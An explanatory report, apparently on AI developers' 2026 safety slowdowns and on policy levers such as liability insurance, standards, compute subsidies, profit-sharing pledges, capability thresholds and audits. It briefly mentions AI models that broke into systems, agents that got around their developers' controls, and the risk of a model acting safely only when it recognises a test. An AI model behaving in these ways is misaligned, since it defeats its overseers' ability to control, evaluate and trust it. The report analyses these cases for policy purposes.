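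The other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He also argued that a delay would be more useful now than in 2023, when people proposed a pause but models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks of powerful AI. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". On this account, Anthropic's values stayed the same, but its estimates of the danger and of the benefits of waiting rose.

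### Other possible motives

Self-interest alone can explain much of the security work. If a rival or a foreign government stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, Anthropic would lose much of the value of training it. The prospectus gave theft as the reason, and the November essay added alignment. The company has less to gain commercially from another part of the new work, which is checking whether researchers can still monitor a model after a change to its design.

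Anthropic's stock market listing explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the decision to delay. The company chose the delay before its shares began trading on 19 November, and it named the delay among the risks to investors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained rivals, and reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. A company trying only to raise its share price would be unlikely to start with such a delay. But eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible leadership.

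Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay, which they already knew about. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Nolan reported that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, though the company hadn't confirmed them.

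Fear of regulation is harder to judge, because Amodei is asking for a binding law, though he may fear a worse one. Johnson notes that voters had shown their anger at AI in the midterm elections earlier in November, and that the Democrats' leader in the House had called AI regulation a top priority. A company that already follows a mild version of a rule can better influence the final version. A record of caution could also help Anthropic defend itself in court, for example against the advocacy groups that accuse it of knowingly building dangerous models.

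Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said it was not a safe lab. If careful people are reluctant to work there, the company loses one of the advantages it claims over its rivals.

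Conviction may still have played a part in these decisions. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Conviction is most believable when a company gives up a lot for little reward. The decision not to release Claude in 2022 fits that description fairly well, if Amodei's account is accurate. The November 2026 delay is weaker evidence because so many other motives also favored it.

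### Which decisions become public

| Date | Decision | What led to it, on the available accounts | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI shortens safety tests | Pressure from rivals | Press report |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Rivals' progress | Published policy |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Concern about the model's abilities | Company statement |
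| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Company statement |
| August 2026 | Anthropic slows some training | Break-ins by its own models | Company statement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | Agents that got around its controls | Company statement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | Press report |
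| September 2026 (disclosed) | Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Chief executive's statement |
| October 2026 (disclosed) | Anthropic postpones pre-training | Higher security standards | Prospectus |

Competition was a reason for both reductions. Three of the seven increases followed incidents involving the company's own models, as one would expect if managers had underestimated the risk and an accident led them to correct their estimate. OpenAI itself seems to have lost little from the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that it was reacting less to those losses than to what it might lose in another accident.

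The list almost certainly makes developers look more careful than they are. Companies announced most of the increases themselves, while the public learned of the cut in testing time because people talked to a newspaper. A manager can drop a test or shorten a review without telling anyone outside the company. If developers made ten cuts and ten increases, and the public heard about two cuts and eight increases, safety effort would seem to be rising quickly when it might not be rising at all. Some increases stay hidden too, as Anthropic's did for part of August.

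Even the announced decisions are hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its training run. The blog still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Without the safety concerns, the run might have started in November, or a lack of chips or data might have delayed it anyway. Likewise, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers in October, or skipped it for a better version.

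## Measures that change the incentive

Most of the slowdowns of 2026 were voluntary, so the companies could end them at any time. Laws, contracts and subsidies could make caution more profitable or harder to abandon. Each measure addresses only some of the causes of under-investment.

| Measure | What it changes | Best support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Raises the developer's private loss | Models, and experience with nuclear power |
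| Minimum standards | Remove the gain from cutting corners | Models, and experience with aircraft and medicines |
| Compute prices and subsidies | Change the cost of safety and of speed | A model |
| Profit sharing | Makes losing the race less painful | A model |
| Agreements between developers | Lower the cost of being careful | Models, and a little evidence from AI |
| Disclosure and audits | Reduce ignorance and make promises easier to check | An experiment with polluting factories, and a little evidence from AI |

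### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability raises a developer's private loss only if the developer can pay and the victims can prove who harmed them. Compulsory insurance could help when a developer is too small to pay. Without insurance, the $10 billion start-up described earlier would do best to spend nothing on safety. If it had to buy $100 billion of cover from an insurer that checked its precautions and based the premium on them, it would do best to spend about $279 million, which would reduce the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 690.

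A fair premium would then be about $144 million. A start-up that expected to earn less than the combined $424 million would drop the project, which is often the right outcome when a product's earnings can't cover the cost of its risk.

Insurance doesn't make harm easier to prove. If victims could win only one case in four, the insurer would expect to pay a quarter as much, and the start-up's best level of safety spending would drop to about $79 million. The start-up might also be unable to buy the policy, since insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their existing cover.

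The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners must buy private insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared pool. These two layers now provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability beyond that. The pool gives each owner a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors, and a similar pool could do the same for AI developers. But $16 billion is less than 0.2% of the $10 trillion disaster considered earlier, and a limit on liability removes the financial reason to prevent larger losses. The worst US reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, used only a small part of the available coverage, so nobody knows how well the pool would work after a major disaster.

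Legislators could also weaken liability when they pass other safety rules, for example by protecting any company that complies. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants new regulation to leave civil liability in place.

### Minimum standards and the price of breaking them

A minimum standard that binds every developer can restore the safety spending that each would otherwise cut to protect its lead, and a stricter standard could also correct for harm to outsiders.

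Developers will follow the rule only if they expect breaking it to cost them more than complying. In the basic example, spending the $1,276 million that is best for society would leave the developer about $522 million worse off than spending $611 million and accepting the higher risk. If inspectors caught one breach in four, the fine would have to be nearly $2.1 billion to offset that difference.

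California's law on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation, far too little to matter on this scale. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum would be roughly $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, about four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These laws don't require companies to spend a set amount on safety, so the comparison shows only how large a fine might need to be.

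### When a weak standard lowers safety

A standard can also reduce safety if it binds the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as reading medical scans.

Let b₀ be the safety level when the developer hands over the model, and b₁ the final level, which can't be lower. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r · b₁. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Their profits are

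developer: δ · r · b₁ − c₀ · b₀²

specialist: (1 − δ) · r · b₁ − c₁ · (b₁ − b₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each of them. Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly.

1. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 of safety. The product reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.
2. The government then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49.
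3. The developer stops working on safety, because the specialist now has to reach 0.49 whatever the developer does.
4. The specialist spends 0.2401 on safety and receives 0.245 in revenue. It still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in business.
5. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than without the rule. The developer's profit rises to 0.245.

With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety to the level of the standard, a loss of up to a quarter. If the standard is below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by dropping its safety work than it would save. If the standard is above 0.50, it requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it.

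In general, the rule backfires when the standard is below the unregulated level and the developer earns more by leaving the specialist to meet it. If the specialist can afford to do all the work, this happens when

unregulated safety − standard < δ · r / (4 · c₀)

Laufer and colleagues prove that a range of harmful standards exists whenever the two companies share revenue and their costs have this form. The range is wider when the developer takes a larger share of revenue.

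A law that binds both companies can produce the opposite result. Suppose it makes each company add e more safety than it would have chosen. The developer's profit changes by δ · r · e − c₀ · e², and the specialist's by (1 − δ) · r · e − c₁ · e². Both companies gain if e is smaller than both δ · r / c₀ and (1 − δ) · r / c₁.

In the example, both companies gain if e is below 0.5, and they gain most when e is 0.25. The developer must then reach a safety level of 0.50 and the finished product 1.00. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

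The companies couldn't rely on a promise to do this, because once the developer had reached 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 and stopping at 0.75. The law helps both companies by making the promise binding. A standard of 1.00 for the specialist alone would also produce a safety level of 1.00, but the developer would do just enough to keep the specialist in business, leaving the specialist with no profit.

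This evidence comes entirely from a model. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 cases of a version in which the companies choose both performance and safety, and again found that weak rules for the specialist could backfire. Their result is a good reason to be wary of laws that regulate only the uses of AI. It provides little evidence about rival frontier developers or harm to outsiders, because the model's companies invest in safety only when customers will pay for it.

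### Compute prices and subsidies

A government could also tax or subsidise compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The developer with better performance is more likely to win the race. In their model,

performance = B · (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A · (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

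Odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, while α and β measure how well each improves with more compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less for both purposes. If the developers are identical, safety improves only when

θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff for θ is 1. A price increase leads a developer with a 10% risk of disaster to halve both its safety and performance compute. If θ is 2, the risk falls to 7.3%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the risk rises to 11.7%, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker system.

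Nobody knows θ for frontier models, so a tax on compute could raise or lower the risk. The safety-tax experiments described earlier measure how much performance a model loses through safety training, not how much more safety work a stronger model needs, so they can't be used to estimate θ.

In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend heavily on safety instead of speed. A small subsidy may do harm by bringing a weaker developer level with its rival. The result for large subsidies assumes that the winner's prize doesn't grow with performance. A developer that profits from faster progress even without rivals might spend the subsidy on going faster.

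Jensen and colleagues find that when a government helps a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival, safety often falls, because the rival cuts more corners to keep up. Helping the more careful developer works better when only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. They checked these results by computer at many chosen parameter values but did not prove them, and no government has tried the policy.

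A subsidy only for safety work would be more direct. If the government paid half of every safety dollar in the basic example, the developer would increase its total safety spending by $100 million. To reach the level that is best for society, the government would have to pay 99%, or about $1.26 billion. That would be good value for the harm it prevented, but a developer offered that much would be very tempted to relabel capability research as safety. Spending on shared tools, such as tests for dangerous abilities, would be easier to check, and other developers could use the tools too.

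### Sharing the winnings

Under the Windfall Clause described earlier, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profit, so a firm has less to lose if its rival wins. Getting developers to sign and then keep their word is difficult. Bova and colleagues compare signing early, before anyone is ahead, with signing late, when everyone knows who leads.

Take the earlier leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, which chose a safety level of 0.25 without a clause. Let s be this safety level and v the value the leader puts on giving away a dollar. The smallest share of the prize it must pledge to make full safety its best choice is

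(1 − s) / (1 − (1 − v) · s)

If v is 60 cents, the leader must pledge 83%. Its expected payoff still rises from 0.25 to 0.67, because it is now certain to avoid disaster. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.53.

The leader gains from this pledge if v is at least s / (1 + s), where s is its original safety level. This threshold is 20 cents when s is 0.25 and 47 cents when s is 0.90. A leader that already takes every precaution has no reason to sign. Firms therefore have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous. A firm that signs early and later takes the lead would rarely want to cancel the pledge, though it might want to weaken it.

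The closest real example is OpenAI's cap on investor returns. In 2019, the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The cap was one company's rule rather than a pact between rivals, but its removal shows that a company can abandon such a promise before any windfall arrives.

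### What makes rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. A developer should be more willing to be careful if

- it trusts its rivals to be careful too,
- everyone gains a lot when all are careful,
- it loses little if it is careful alone,
- it gains little by racing while its rivals are careful,
- everyone suffers when all of them race.

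A small example shows how these factors work together. Suppose mutual caution is worth 80 to a developer, being careful alone 40, racing against a careful rival 70 and mutual racing 50. If t is the chance that the rival will be careful, caution is the better choice when

80t + 40(1 − t) > 70t + 50(1 − t)

The developer must therefore think its rival more than 50% likely to be careful. The table changes one payoff at a time.

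| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Mutual caution is worth 90, not 80 | 33% |
| Being careful alone is worth 45, not 40 | 33% |
| Racing against a careful rival is worth 60, not 70 | 33% |
| Mutual racing is worth 45, not 50 | 33% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust would be enough to stop developers from racing. They would need a penalty for racing or some way to respond to it later.

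By late 2026, the summer's break-ins had made the shared danger clearer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted common limits. But a company that was careful alone still risked falling behind. Mathur reports that Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial. Companies may also have had more to gain from racing secretly, because they can now use each new model to speed up work on the next.

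Trust was perhaps the weakest factor. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November OpenAI post, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

Setting a good example can help, as Amodei argues with his "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that the "top" is still far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei partly accepts. This point is a strong reply to the claim that a careful company must stay in front, though a company far behind would probably have little influence.

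### Common thresholds

Altman and Brockman propose shared standards that would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". They cite the "real competitive cost" of OpenAI's September pause. Their argument fits the race models described earlier.

OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The idea builds on an essay of 22 November by Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He called for developers to agree on how to measure progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also wants evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, even if it behaves as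 intended.

OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a whole text probability P, and the text contains N tokens, then

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If another company divides the same text into twice as many tokens, and its model gives the whole text the same probability, that model's perplexity is only about 2.8, though it predicts the text equally well.

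Companies could avoid this problem by measuring prediction per letter, but they would still have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek technology site Infocom, Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but outsiders can't verify them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

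OpenAI says it will work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". But rivals that agree to slow down may breach competition law, because their agreement can restrict supply. Legislation could remove that risk and bind companies that would rather not join.

### Mandatory testing and a waiting period

Amodei wants legislation because one careless company could endanger the public even if the rest behaved well. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster if they follow the rules and a 10% risk if they don't. The chance of at least one disaster is 4.9% if all five comply and 13.5% if one doesn't.

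In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring independent testing of the most powerful models and giving the government power to delay or block their release. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's.

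Amodei's November proposal would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it themselves, and regulators could block either step. This would matter for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release.

Experience in other industries supports giving regulators such power, provided they use it independently. In the early 1960s, the US drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after the US aviation regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's staff. AI regulators might depend even more on developers, because developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models.

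Amodei has proposed a 60- to 90-day wait before new models are used for capability research, longer than the wait Anthropic has adopted. If new models arrived every 120 days, a 60-day wait would keep the newest one out of that research half the time. If they arrived every 60 days, the newest model would never be available for it. The rule would therefore slow companies more as AI sped up their work.

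A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough for the new model to count as much more capable. It might also label capability research as safety research. A regulator would need access to the company's internal systems to notice either, which is one reason Amodei also wants evaluators inside every frontier company. Support for a waiting period comes from models of AI progress, and Anthropic's own experiment is too recent to show whether a company would stick to one.

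The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less demanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord could help companies trust one another if the auditors publish what they find.

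### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure laws mainly reduce ignorance. With the information disclosed, customers, investors and governments can see which developers are careful, and developers can learn about one another's accidents, which they might otherwise repeat.

| Place | Main duties for the largest developers | When |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
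| New York | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| European Union | Test the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce their serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

California mostly requires companies to publish their own plans and follow them. A company could comply with a weak plan, but everyone could see that it was weak. The EU goes further by requiring companies to assess and reduce serious risks, but someone still has to judge whether they have done enough.

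Much also depends on who pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and those factories cut their pollution.

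The same arrangement could work for AI companies, but pollution is much easier to measure than the chance that a model will misbehave. An honest auditor could still miss a dangerous model that recognised the tests. There is little evidence from AI, but Anthropic's disclosures in July led other companies to the fault in Irregular's tests, which suggests that prompt incident reports can help competitors as well as the public.

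### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that regulating frontier developers lets established companies write the rules and then shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also criticizes Amodei for worrying about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would regulate it.

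Fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.15% of the revenue of a company that earned $68 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earned $500 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which reduces this problem, but a small company with a dangerous model may need the rules most because it has the least to lose from a disaster. A threshold based on what a model can do would be safer than one based on revenue, and public money could help small developers pay for the tests.

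The large companies' proposals also deserve scrutiny for what they leave vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's June 2026 framework for federal AI law specified "preemption", the overriding of state laws, far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that would make federal rules work. If Congress passed preemption first, companies could escape state rules before the federal ones existed. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

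### Developers in other countries

A national rule doesn't bind foreign developers. Amodei puts the usual gap between US and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait could shrink a six-month US lead to about four months if Chinese developers didn't slow down, but they might slow somewhat if they rely on copying American models.

This is a serious drawback, but it does not justify rejecting every standard. Better network security and incident reports take little time and can help a country keep its lead by preventing theft. Longer waits are harder to defend without an agreement. Amodei would combine them with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and talks with China. He welcomes the planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which could begin to build the trust needed for a joint slowdown.

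### Compliance without safety

Companies can also satisfy a rule without reducing the danger. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI model might likewise behave safely only when it recognises a test, even if its developer didn't intend this, so a regulator that relied on one standard test could approve a dangerous model. Surprise tests and records of real use would make this less likely, but couldn't rule it out.

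Some critics think even well-enforced pacing would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts doubt Amodei's proposal would stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Under a ban, regulators wouldn't have to decide when safeguards are good enough, but they would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent and find anyone building one in secret.
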